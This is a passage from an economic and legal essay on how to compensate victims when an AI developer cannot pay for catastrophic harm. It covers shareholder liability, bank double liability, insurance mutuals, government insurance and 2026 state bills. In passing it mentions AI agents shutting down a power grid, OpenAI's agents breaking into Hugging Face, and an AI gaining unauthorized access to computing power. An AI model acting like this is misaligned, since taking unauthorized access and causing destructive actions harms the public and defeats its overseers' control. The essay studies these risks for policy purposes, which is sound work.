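Companies that own shares would also have to pay. Amazon, which held 14.6 percent of Anthropic when trading began, would owe about $44bn of a $300bn shortfall at Anthropic, or roughly a third of Amazon's cash. The OpenAI Foundation could pay very little of its part of a shortfall at OpenAI, because nearly all of its wealth is OpenAI stock.

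The outcome is hardest to defend for the engineer, who has little say over the company but loses a job, their savings and everything else they own. Hansmann and Kraakman suggest that courts could reduce damages when the owners are poorly diversified. They would also apply the rule only to claims filed at least two years after its adoption, which would give people time to sell their shares or buy insurance. Lawmakers could go further and exempt shares that employees are not yet allowed to sell.

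Capping each shareholder's liability protects small owners from the worst outcomes but leaves more harm uncompensated. If each shareholder owed at most the pre-accident value of their shares, together they would owe at most $1,000bn, enough to cover the whole $300bn shortfall. After the $2,000bn accident described earlier, that amount would cover the $999bn left unpaid if the business kept its value, but only about half of the $1,909bn left unpaid if the future profits vanished.

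The cap would have to be based on market value. American banking law based its cap on par value, a nominal amount printed on each share, which was once close to what investors paid. Today par value is usually a fraction of a cent or a few cents. Amazon's is one cent, so a cap at par would limit its shareholders' combined liability to about $0.1bn.

### Choosing the date

Suppose a developer's AI agents shut down a power grid on Monday, and the developer's managers realize that day that victims will sue. The share price halves on Tuesday, the first victims sue on Friday, and a court gives judgment four years later.

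If only people who own shares at the time of the judgment have to pay, anyone with money will have sold long before then to people with none. Even a cutoff three days after the accident would leave shareholders time to sell. Charging those who owned shares on the day of the accident prevents this, but some harms have no clear date. Criminals might use a stolen model for years, and a court would have to divide the damages among everyone who had owned shares in that time.

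Hansmann and Kraakman propose the earliest of three dates: when victims file their claims, when managers learn that claims are highly probable, or when the company dissolves without a successor. In the power grid case, that date is Monday. Managers could announce the date. If they did not, a court would set it, choosing the earliest plausible day in doubtful cases.

People who bought shares after that date would owe nothing for the accident. This matters for a developer that needs new capital to survive, since few investors would buy shares that came with an unknown liability. But the new owners might reject a reasonable settlement, because the old owners would pay most of the cost of losing in court. Hansmann and Kraakman would therefore require managers to protect the old owners, for example by buying insurance against the judgment or appointing a separate committee to negotiate.

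### Sending the bills

A bankruptcy trustee already collects debts from thousands of a failed company's customers. Hansmann and Kraakman think billing shareholders would be similar, because the main question is how many shares each person held on the chosen date. Shareholders who contested the bill and lost would pay the extra cost of collecting from them. A mutual fund would pay from its own assets, and its investors would owe money only if the fund could not pay. This rule would prevent an owner from avoiding liability by holding shares through a company with no assets.

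A weakness of their plan is that it would pay lenders and suppliers before victims in the bankruptcy, since victims could turn to the shareholders. In the example, lenders and suppliers are owed $240bn, so they would take all $190bn of the company's assets, and the shareholders would owe victims the full $400bn. If the court collected half of that, victims would receive $200bn. Under the current order of payment, they would receive $250bn: $100bn from the company and $150bn from the shareholders, which is half of the remaining $300bn. Victims therefore do worse under the proposed order unless the court collects the full amount shareholders owe.

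### Owners who cannot pay or be reached

In *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability*, Grundfest (1992) argued that financial markets would defeat any rule making shareholders pay beyond their investment. Shares in dangerous companies would be worth more to people who would never pay what they owed, so these people would end up owning them. Investors who could pay would hold safer shares and use other financial contracts to get much the same mix of risks as before.

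How fast this happened would depend on the size and likelihood of the shortfall. If the $300bn shortfall has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, an owner who can pay expects to lose $3 a year on each $1,000 of stock. An owner whom courts cannot reach avoids that cost, but saving $3 is a weak reason to rearrange the ownership of a company worth $1,000bn. If the shortfall could be $2,000bn and had a 5 percent chance each year, the saving would be $100 a year on each $1,000. Owners would therefore avoid the rule most at the most dangerous companies, where it was most needed.

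Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, answered Grundfest's four main routes of escape.

- **Replacing shares with other securities.** A company might leave a few shares with people who have no money and raise the rest through bonds that convert into shares. A court could treat those bonds as shares.
- **Special funds.** A bank might set up a fund that holds only one dangerous stock and sells investors debt and options instead of shares. A court could bill the fund's investors according to how much they put in.
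- **Small shareholders.** Collecting a few hundred dollars from each of them might cost too much. Congress could put all the claims in one federal court and make people who refuse to pay cover the costs.
- **Foreign shareholders.** Their home courts might refuse to enforce the bill. The United States could require owners within reach of its courts to hold, say, 60 percent of a company in a dangerous industry, unless the company bought a very large amount of insurance.

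Hansmann and Kraakman admit that the 60 percent figure is arbitrary and that foreign owners are the hardest problem. This problem already applies to AI, since the Japanese company SoftBank is among OpenAI's largest owners.

Some people sell the service of being hard to sue. After American states removed limits on liability for oil spills, a Texas trader offered, for at least 20 cents a barrel, to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, according to a 1990 newspaper report that Hansmann and Kraakman quote. He planned to sell his American property and move to Switzerland with his family. Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that many such people could buy a chemical company, because lenders won't accept specialized equipment as security, so the buyer would need a fortune in cash. This argument is weaker for AI because separate financing companies already own many of the chips that developers use, and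 a buyer with little money could rent them. But the buyer would still have to pay for research.

Janet Cooper Alexander, a law professor at Stanford, argued in 1992 that existing rules about which courts have power over whom, and which state's law applies, would stop a single state from imposing pro rata liability. A California court might have no power over someone in Ohio whose only link to the accident was owning 20 shares in the company. She also showed how Congress could solve much of this with a federal law. Hansmann and Kraakman had hoped states could act alone, but they accepted a federal version in their reply to Grundfest. A frontier developer has shareholders in every state, so federal law seems the only realistic option.

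### Trading, diversification and watching other owners

Joint liability is the main source of the two problems Easterbrook and Fischel feared: that owners would have to watch one another and that shares would lose their single market price. Under pro rata liability, the bill on $1,000 of stock is $300 no matter who else owns the company. The share can therefore have a single market price, except for buyers who expect to go bankrupt or avoid paying. *Limited liability and shares’ pricing* uses a standard model of how investors price risk and also concludes that pro rata liability keeps the pricing and trading benefits of limited liability.

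Pro rata liability makes a large stake in one company riskier, so diversification becomes more valuable. Hansmann and Kraakman acknowledge that fewer investors would then want a stake big enough to make challenging the managers worthwhile. Ordinary savers could avoid most of the risk by holding broad funds. Some might still leave the stock market out of fear, though people drive cars every day with unlimited personal liability for the accidents they cause.

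Critics can also say that the rule is rarely needed, since few large public companies have gone bankrupt because of torts. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that counting bankruptcies understates the problem. If a company worth $3bn does $10bn of harm, its victims may settle for $2.5bn because a trial could win them at most $3bn. The company then survives, so the $7.5bn of uncompensated harm doesn't appear in bankruptcy statistics.

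### Whether developers would take more care

In the earlier model of spending on care, the owners of the example developer could lose $1,000bn and spent $2.2bn on preventing a $2,000bn accident. If the business keeps its value and a court can collect half of the $1,000bn shortfall from shareholders, the owners have $1,500bn at stake and would spend about $2.9bn. That would close more than half of the gap between $2.2bn and the efficient $3.5bn. Even partial collection would do a lot of good if managers followed the owners' interests.

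Some people doubt that shareholders influence managers enough for liability beyond their investment to work. Hansmann and Kraakman respond with the example of a company that has $2bn of assets and does $3bn of harm. If shareholders' lack of control would excuse them from paying the last $1bn, it would also excuse the company from paying the first $2bn, since the same shareholders bear that loss. They add that managers already respond to the share price, which would fall if investors expected to have to pay large damages.

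That answer works better for Microsoft than for a developer whose founders hold the votes. Pro rata liability gives diversified owners a much stronger reason to want safety, but the founder in the table, who makes the decisions, already stands to lose $150bn, and the liability raises this only to $167bn.

### Seventy years of double liability in American banking

American banks provide most of the evidence on extended liability. From the 1860s to the 1930s, shareholders of a failed national bank could lose their investment and also owe up to the par value of their shares. The law, quoted in *Does "Skin in the Game" Reduce Risk Taking?* (Mitchener and Richardson, 2013), held them liable "equally and ratably, and not for one another", so their liability was pro rata as well as capped. Many states had similar rules for the banks they chartered.

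Tufts and Tufts (2021), in *Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks*, used the federal regulator's records to measure how much money the rule produced. Regulators billed shareholders for $181m and collected $95m, or 52 percent. The $95m was 16 percent of everything they paid to depositors and other unsecured creditors. In a tenth of the cases they collected less than 18 percent of the bill, and in another tenth more than 85 percent.

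If the example developer's shareholders were billed $300bn and paid at the average rate, victims would receive $156bn. Collecting from modern funds should be easier than collecting from shareholders of small-town banks, but the rate could be lower for a company with a few very large, undiversified owners.

Courts had to block many of the ways to avoid liability that Grundfest later described. An insider who "sold" shares to a penniless friend still owed the money. If a holding company owned the shares, its own shareholders had to pay. Someone with $100 of stock and a $100 deposit could not subtract the deposit from what they owed, and had to pay in full while waiting with other depositors. Late payments accrued interest. The system was workable but complicated, and more than 50 Supreme Court decisions dealt with it.

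Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller, two law professors, studied the same system in 1992. By their figures, which Mitchener and Richardson cite, regulators recovered $68.4m between 1865 and 1934, about 28 percent of creditors' losses. Macey and Miller also found that between 1913 and 1928, owners voluntarily closed nearly three national banks for each one that regulators closed. Owners who feared having to pay had good reason to close a weak bank while it could still repay its depositors. AI developers may get no such financial warning, because a company can be healthy until a catastrophe happens.

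Mitchener and Richardson tested whether the rule made banks more cautious. Using balance sheets for each state from 1910 to 1955, they compared state-chartered banks with national banks in the same state, which shared the local economy but followed the same federal rules everywhere. Banks under double liability or stricter rules held about 50 cents less in assets for each dollar of their owners' money, when the average was around $7. They also had more of their owners' money relative to their loans, by about 1.7 percentage points on an average of 20 percent, so they could survive bigger losses.

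*Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001) finds that double liability reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee stability when trouble was widespread. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* compares about 4,400 state-regulated banks of similar size in neighboring states during the Great Depression and finds 30 percent fewer failures where shareholders had extra liability.

Economists who compared banks in New York and New Jersey, however, found no sign that double liability had reduced risk before the Depression. They suggested that depositors who felt better protected watched their banks less closely, which offset the owners' extra caution. This offset should be smaller for AI accidents, because most potential victims aren't watching the developer anyway. A bigger problem with applying the bank studies to AI is that bank managers often owned much of the stock and had other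 wealth to lose, so the rule directly affected the people making the loans.

Double liability ended in the 1930s for reasons that also matter for AI developers. So many banks failed at once that shareholders were often in financial trouble themselves and could not pay. Share ownership had spread during the 1920s to people with no other connection to the bank, who were shocked to be billed for its losses. Politicians also wanted investors to put new money into banks, but the threat of losing more than they put in discouraged investors from doing so. Congress turned to deposit insurance and stricter capital rules instead.

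### California and American Express

From 1849 until 1931, California made shareholders liable pro rata for all of a company's debts, even if the company was from another state. Hansmann and Kraakman note that the state's industry and commerce developed anyway. They also point to England, which had almost 1,000 companies with transferable shares and joint unlimited liability by 1844, some with thousands of shareholders. These cases show that large companies can raise money without limited liability. But California also had gold, oil and very good farmland, so it might have grown even faster with limited liability.

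American Express, a more recent example, remained an unincorporated company until 1965, and its shareholders had unlimited liability although the shares traded publicly. In 1963 one of its subsidiaries turned out to have issued receipts for huge amounts of salad oil that did not exist. Lenders who had relied on the receipts claimed about $150m, and American Express shares lost nearly half of their value. The company offered about $60m to settle, and the shareholders never had to pay anything themselves. Investors were evidently willing to hold and trade such shares even in a crisis, but the case provides no evidence about collecting from them.

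Goldman Sachs also kept unlimited liability until 1999, as the Heritage Foundation (2017) points out, though its owners were partners who worked closely together. The Heritage Foundation argues that without government guarantees, banks might choose extended liability to attract depositors at lower interest rates. An AI developer has much less reason to choose it, because the strangers it might injure don't provide it with funding as depositors do for a bank.

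### Recent proposals and how few concern AI

Hardly anyone has proposed extending shareholder liability specifically for AI developers. Gabriel Weil's work on catastrophic AI risk relies mainly on punitive damages and compulsory insurance. Arbel and colleagues discuss the liability of people who own companies run by AI agents, which is a different problem. The main new ideas of 2026 are about companies in general.

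*Against Limited Liability* (LoPucki, 2026) proposes a federal law that would make the people who actually control a company liable for its torts, whether or not they own shares. Whoever was in control at the time of the wrongful act would owe the money, even if the injury came later. If a developer released a dangerous model that later caused a blackout, for example, the people liable might be those in control at the release. Victims could usually sue a few controllers in one case instead of collecting from thousands of shareholders. Foreign owners would have to accept the jurisdiction of American courts, and anyone who left a judgment unpaid could no longer do business in the United States.

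This plan fits founder-controlled developers better than pro rata liability, because it puts the duty on the people who make the decisions. But a founder with $17bn outside the company could pay less than 6 percent of a $300bn shortfall, so the plan would do much more to prevent harm than to compensate victims. It might also apply to people who control a company without owning any of it, possibly including Anthropic's trustees. Hansmann and Kraakman warned that managers who face personal liability for a company's whole losses may become far too cautious or, more likely, resign. People with too little money to fear a lawsuit might take the job for a very high salary.

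Valaquenta, in *Of Equitable Liability* (2026), would keep limited liability but make shareholders pay for it. Each shareholder would buy a renewable certificate from a regulated underwriter, and the underwriters would pay victims

max(H − A, 0),

where H is the harm the law recognizes and A is everything the company and its insurance can pay. In the example this is $300bn. If it has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, a fair price would be $3 a year for each $1,000 of stock, before the underwriter's costs. A household with $2,000 of stock would pay about $6 and could never receive a bill.

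The prices would be useful because a developer that became more dangerous would quickly become more expensive to own. But they would probably be much higher than $3. Buyers of the catastrophe bonds that AI Frontiers described would want five to seven times the expected loss, or $15 to $21 for each $1,000 of stock. The underwriters would also need $300bn available for one company, more than a quarter of the combined surplus that Trout found at all American property and liability insurers. Valaquenta recognizes that underwriters might refuse cover, and that rising premiums and falling share prices might reinforce each other.

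### When more owners can share the whole loss

To the extent that courts can collect, pro rata liability restores the Arrow–Lind condition that the people sharing a loss pay all of it.

In the earlier example of a 1 percent chance of $2,000bn of harm, the shareholders had a risk premium of about $0.1bn, and the ten million households that bore the unpaid half had one of about $3.3bn. If the shareholders had to pay for all the harm, they would lose 2 percent of their wealth in the accident instead of 1 percent. Their premium would rise to about $0.4bn, and the households' premium would fall to zero. Making the diversified shareholders pay the second $1,000bn would therefore reduce the total risk premium from $3.4bn to $0.4bn, and would also give them a reason to prevent the harm.

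Extended liability can't do the same for a loss that damages the whole economy. If the accident also cut shareholders' other wealth by 30 percent, an extra bill of $1,000bn would hurt them as much as a bill of about $2,000bn in normal times. Funds would have to sell shares to pay it while prices were already falling. The rule could still help the people who had lost most, but only if shareholders were better able to pay than bank shareholders were in the 1930s.

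## Insurance, shared funds and state backing for the unpaid part

Besides shareholders, lawmakers could turn to insurers, rival developers, bond investors or taxpayers for the money that a bankrupt developer can't pay. The American nuclear industry has relied on a mixture of these since 1957, when Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act, and many proposals for AI borrow from that law.

### How Price–Anderson pays for a nuclear accident

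In the 1950s, electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors because an accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage. The Price-Anderson Act now provides money in three layers.

1. **The operator's insurance.** Since 2024, each large nuclear plant has had to carry $500m of liability insurance.
2. **Payments by all operators.** If the damage exceeds $500m, every operator owes up to about $158m for each of its reactors, wherever the accident happened. It pays at most about $25m per reactor in any year. With about 95 reactors, this layer comes to roughly $15bn.
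3. **Congress.** Once the first two layers are empty, operators owe nothing more unless Congress decides otherwise. The act commits Congress to consider how to compensate the remaining victims, but it sets no money aside.

No accident has yet required the second layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the worst accident at an American nuclear power plant, cost insurers about $71m. A much worse accident could easily exhaust both layers. Japan's government estimates the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20tn, roughly eight times the combined amount in the two layers.

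The shared layer gives each operator a reason to care how the others run their plants. After Three Mile Island, the operators set up an institute that inspects plants and spreads good practice. Trout describes a case in which a utility ignored warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs as a result. The shared payments may explain only part of the operators' vigilance, because they also feared that another accident would turn the public against all of them.

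In 2024 Trout proposed a similar system for AI, with compulsory insurance and strict liability that falls only on the developer, up to a cap. He argued that a cap does no harm if it is well above what the developer could pay anyway. He expected liability above $200bn to lead to little extra care. That condition has become much harder to meet, since $200bn was more than three times Anthropic's value in mid-2025 but less than a seventh of its value at the share sale.

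### Compulsory insurance

Owners have no financial reason to insure against damage they would never have to pay for, so insurance against the largest losses would have to be compulsory. The voluntary market is also unsettled. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes start-ups entering it while some established insurers exclude AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes government measures to strengthen the market.

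Trout recommends requiring a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through a single mutual, an insurer that its customers own. A developer could not satisfy the rule with a captive, an insurer that it alone owns, such as BP had. A captive's money comes from its parent, and the parent doesn't have to convince any outsider that it is safe.

Mutuals have improved safety before. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) describes a fire insurance mutual, founded by Benjamin Franklin in Philadelphia in 1752, that encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes an AI mutual that would enforce standards, investigate incidents and pay for shared safety research. Lawsuits are a poor way to investigate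 incidents because most settle before any expert has established what went wrong.

A single compulsory insurer avoids two problems that arise when insurers compete. A strict insurer loses customers to a lenient one, and an insurer that pays for safety research also helps its rivals. A monopoly might overcharge, but if it is a mutual, the surplus belongs to its customers.

The insurer also has a reason to judge risk accurately. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points to American car insurers, which pay for crashes and therefore fund an institute that rates the safety of cars. An auditor hired by the developer has no such stake in accuracy.

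Suppose commercial insurers covered $20bn of one developer's liability. This would help victims more than giving the company an extra $20bn in cash, because a liability policy usually pays victims directly and other creditors can't share the money. In the bankruptcy example, where victims recovered $100bn of the $400bn they were owed, the policy would raise their total to about $118bn, while the cash would raise it only to $113bn. The policy would add little to what the owners can lose, so it would make the developer more careful mainly through the insurer's inspections and conditions.

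A mutual could raise much more by charging its members after an accident. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have the values in the earlier table, and Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are worth $2tn each. The seven would then be worth about $12.5tn, and if each promised 2 percent of its value, the mutual could raise $250bn. It would raise less if the accident reduced the value of every AI company.

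### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

Insurers normally set premiums from records of past losses, and no such records exist for an AI catastrophe. Nuclear insurers had the same difficulty, and Trout notes that they used models of how a reactor could fail, along with regular inspections by specialized engineers. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the federal government has required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks for years, and he wants the same exercise for severe AI risks.

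These precedents are only partly reassuring, because engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands large AI models. But even an inaccurate premium can be better than none. If an insurer charged the example developer for only half of its true risk of doing unpaid damage, the developer would still pay something for a risk that now costs it nothing. A mutual that collects after an accident needs even less information, because it only has to rank its members by risk.

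An outsider's estimate of the risk is also useful because the developers furthest ahead may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. A compulsory premium makes such a developer pay for a risk it doesn't believe in.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could also put up money in advance by buying the catastrophe bonds described earlier. The developer would pay them interest, and a separate company would keep their money in safe assets, so victims' compensation wouldn't depend on anyone's ability to pay after a disaster.

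The amounts are small, however. AI Frontiers describes a hypothetical market in which five developers each pay about $10m a year. At an interest rate of 10 to 14 percent, their $50m would support bonds worth $350m to $500m, and the market might grow to between $3bn and $5bn over several years. At the same rates, covering a $20bn loss would cost $2bn to $2.8bn a year. Covering the $300bn left unpaid by the bankrupt developer in the earlier example would cost $30bn to $42bn a year, about as much as Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

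The bonds could still encourage care if the interest rate depended on an independent safety score, as AI Frontiers proposes. Choosing what triggers a payout is harder. A court ruling is reliable but may take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to a certain amount of computing power, allows quick payment but may not match the harm. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses avoids arguments about blame but weakens each developer's reason to be careful.

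### Making rival developers pay

When an American insurance company fails, state law makes other insurers pay many of its customers' claims. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, every other frontier developer would owe part of the rest.

A shared fund could raise more than any other private source. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have about $427bn in cash and liquid investments, enough to cover the $300bn shortfall. The $999bn left unpaid after the $2,000bn accident is about equal to that cash plus a year of the four companies' operating cash flow. They might be able to pay this over several years if the accident had not also ruined their own AI businesses.

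Friedman prefers, as a default, that the other developers pay nothing until the responsible one has spent all its own money. Its owners would then lose as much as they do now, so their reason to be careful would not change, but its rivals would gain a reason to reduce the risk. If six rivals equally shared a 1 percent chance of a $999bn bill, each would have an expected loss of about $1.7bn, which is a good reason to demand audits or share safety tools. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption for such agreements.

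Friedman would consider helping a developer before it failed if, for example, it was close to a safety breakthrough. This exception seems unwise, since any developer in trouble could make the same claim. His suggestion that the developer repay the money later would reduce the damage.

Careful companies would object to paying for a careless rival, so Friedman proposes charging riskier companies more. If three survivors with risk scores of 5, 3 and 2 shared the $300bn shortfall, they would owe $150bn, $90bn and $60bn. If the first had lowered its score to 4, it would owe about $133bn. But Friedman suggests basing the scores on factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue, which mostly measure how big a developer is. A large, careful company would therefore pay more than a small, reckless one.

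Rivals also can't force a reckless developer to change. A compulsory mutual is the better way to share losses among developers because it could refuse to insure such a developer and so stop it from training new models.

### A government insurer that charges for risk

Only a government could reliably pay $1,000bn, because it can borrow and spread the cost over decades. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes using federal money only as the top layer, above compulsory private insurance and an industry pool for smaller, recurring losses. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) instead proposes that the government insure developers directly and charge a fee for each large training run.

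The fee should depend on how dangerous the run is. In earlier decades, nuclear operators paid the government a fee based only on a plant's maximum power output, so the fee gave them no reason to run the plant more safely. Trout would ask many experts, including the developers, how likely various disasters are. To encourage honest answers, he would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert also predicts what the others will answer, and the method pays people more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If 30 percent say that a disaster is likely but the experts had predicted only 15 percent, those who called it likely earn a bonus.

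Developers would want to understate the danger of their own models, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. But developers could then exaggerate the danger of their rivals' models. The method also can't produce knowledge that none of the experts has.

If the fee did track the danger, it would correct the incentive completely. Suppose the government covers the $1,000bn that the example developer can't pay after a $2,000bn accident. If the developer spent the efficient $3.5bn on care, the fee would be about $2.2bn. If it spent only $2.2bn on care, the fee would rise to $3.2bn, so spending less on care would no longer save it money. A flat fee of $3bn would not improve care, but it would stop the developer from training the model in the earlier example, which earned $6bn and did more expected harm than good.

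Trout would spend the fees on safety research and let developers help choose the projects. Under his matching formula, the total for a project is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. Four developers giving $1m each would secure $16m for a project, while one developer giving $4m would secure only $4m. Research that many developers find useful therefore gets the most public money.

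Opponents of state backing call it a subsidy, and free cover would be one, worth about $3.2bn to the example developer at its present level of care. But victims and taxpayers already bear that risk without being paid for it, and Trout argues that a government can't credibly promise to refuse help after a disaster. Charging a fee would recover some of the cost. The greater danger is that politicians would keep the fee too low, as they did for decades with federal flood insurance, which has had to borrow heavily from the Treasury.

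### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil proposes another way to make developers pay before a catastrophe. When a small accident reveals that a developer was running a much larger risk, he wants the court deciding that case to add punitive damages for the larger risk. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might qualify.

Suppose the way a developer tests its agents creates a 1 percent chance of the $2,000bn accident and a 20 percent chance of a break-in that does $100m of damage. The accident would leave $1,000bn unpaid, so the expected unpaid harm is $10bn. To make the developer bear that $10bn through damages for break-ins, a court would have to award $10bn ÷ 0.2, or $50bn, in punitive damages for each break-in. The example developer could pay that from its cash.

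The award would be 500 times the ordinary damages, though, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards above a single-digit multiple are constitutional. Trout raises this problem and also warns that suitable small accidents may be hard to find, that juries would be guessing at the link to the larger risk, and that a developer might decide it was safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety research. These are strong objections to relying on punitive damages alone. The method also raises no money for victims of the catastrophe itself, unless the state saves the damages for them.

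The main attraction of insurance is that the developer pays for risk before an accident happens. The threat of a later lawsuit can't deter a developer from risking an accident that would end the legal system. Only payments required before such an accident could do so, which leaves insurance premiums, government fees and punitive damages for near misses.

Even a fee becomes impractical when the possible loss is that large. American agencies value each death prevented at roughly $13m, so the deaths of 340 million Americans would count as a loss of about $4,400tn. A developer would owe $4.4bn for a training run with a one-in-a-million chance of causing this, and about $440bn for a run with a one-in-10,000 chance. No developer could pay the second fee, so regulators who believed the risk was that high might as well ban the run directly.

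### Two opposite bills in 2026

Most of these plans assume that a developer is liable. In 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have removed much of this liability, and a nonprofit published a template bill that state legislatures could adopt to expand it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), also known as SB 3444, would exempt AI developers from liability for some incidents that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1bn of property damage. The harm would have to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI system acting on its own in a way that would be a crime for a person. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, must have published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and must have followed the protocol before releasing the model.

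A developer that was merely negligent could therefore owe $900m for a $900m accident and nothing for a $1.1bn one. Victims of a $20bn accident could get nothing from the example developer, even though it has enough cash to pay them in full. A well-designed negligence rule also excuses companies that meet a standard, which can encourage care. But a court sets that standard, whereas SB 3444 would largely have let developers write their own.

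In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, Munis (2026) reports that OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed another that required public safety plans and made developers liable for certain harms to children. Weil told Munis that OpenAI's preferred approach was "pretty indefensible".

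The Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on May 22 without voting on it (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). In July, the governor signed a different bill, SB 315. Both companies had endorsed it, according to Zimmermann's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026). SB 315 requires yearly outside audits from 2028 but gives victims no new right to sue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

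The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, came out later that month. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for harm on a similar scale and for any significant disruption of critical infrastructure. If several developers helped build a model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies.

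The model bill would make it easier for victims to win lawsuits but would not increase what a bankrupt developer could pay them. It exempts passive investors and doesn't require insurance. It could also hinder insurance, because it voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to cover a developer's liability under the act. The drafters seem to have had customers and suppliers in mind, but read literally, the clause would also void a liability policy. A legislature that adopted the bill should add an exception for insurers, and preferably a requirement to insure.

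### Which sources could cover which losses

The table shows how much of the unpaid part each source could cover if a developer has run out of money. Commercial insurers provide the $20bn assumed earlier, and the mutual can charge its surviving members 2 percent of their value.

| Source of money | $5bn unpaid | $20bn unpaid | $300bn unpaid | $1,000bn unpaid | Could it deter a harm that ends the legal system? |
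|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-style layers at their present size | All | Most | Very little | Very little | Through inspections |
| Commercial insurance | All | All | Very little | Very little | Through premiums and inspections |
| Mutual | All | All | Most | About a fifth | Through standards and refusal of cover |
| Catastrophe bonds | Perhaps all, in some years | Up to a quarter | Very little | Very little | Slightly, through interest rates |
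| Other developers, jointly liable | All | All | Probably all | Doubtful | Through pressure from rivals |
| Government insurer | All | All | All | Probably all, by borrowing | Yes, if fees track the danger |
| Punitive damages for near misses | None | None | None | None | Yes, if near misses come first |
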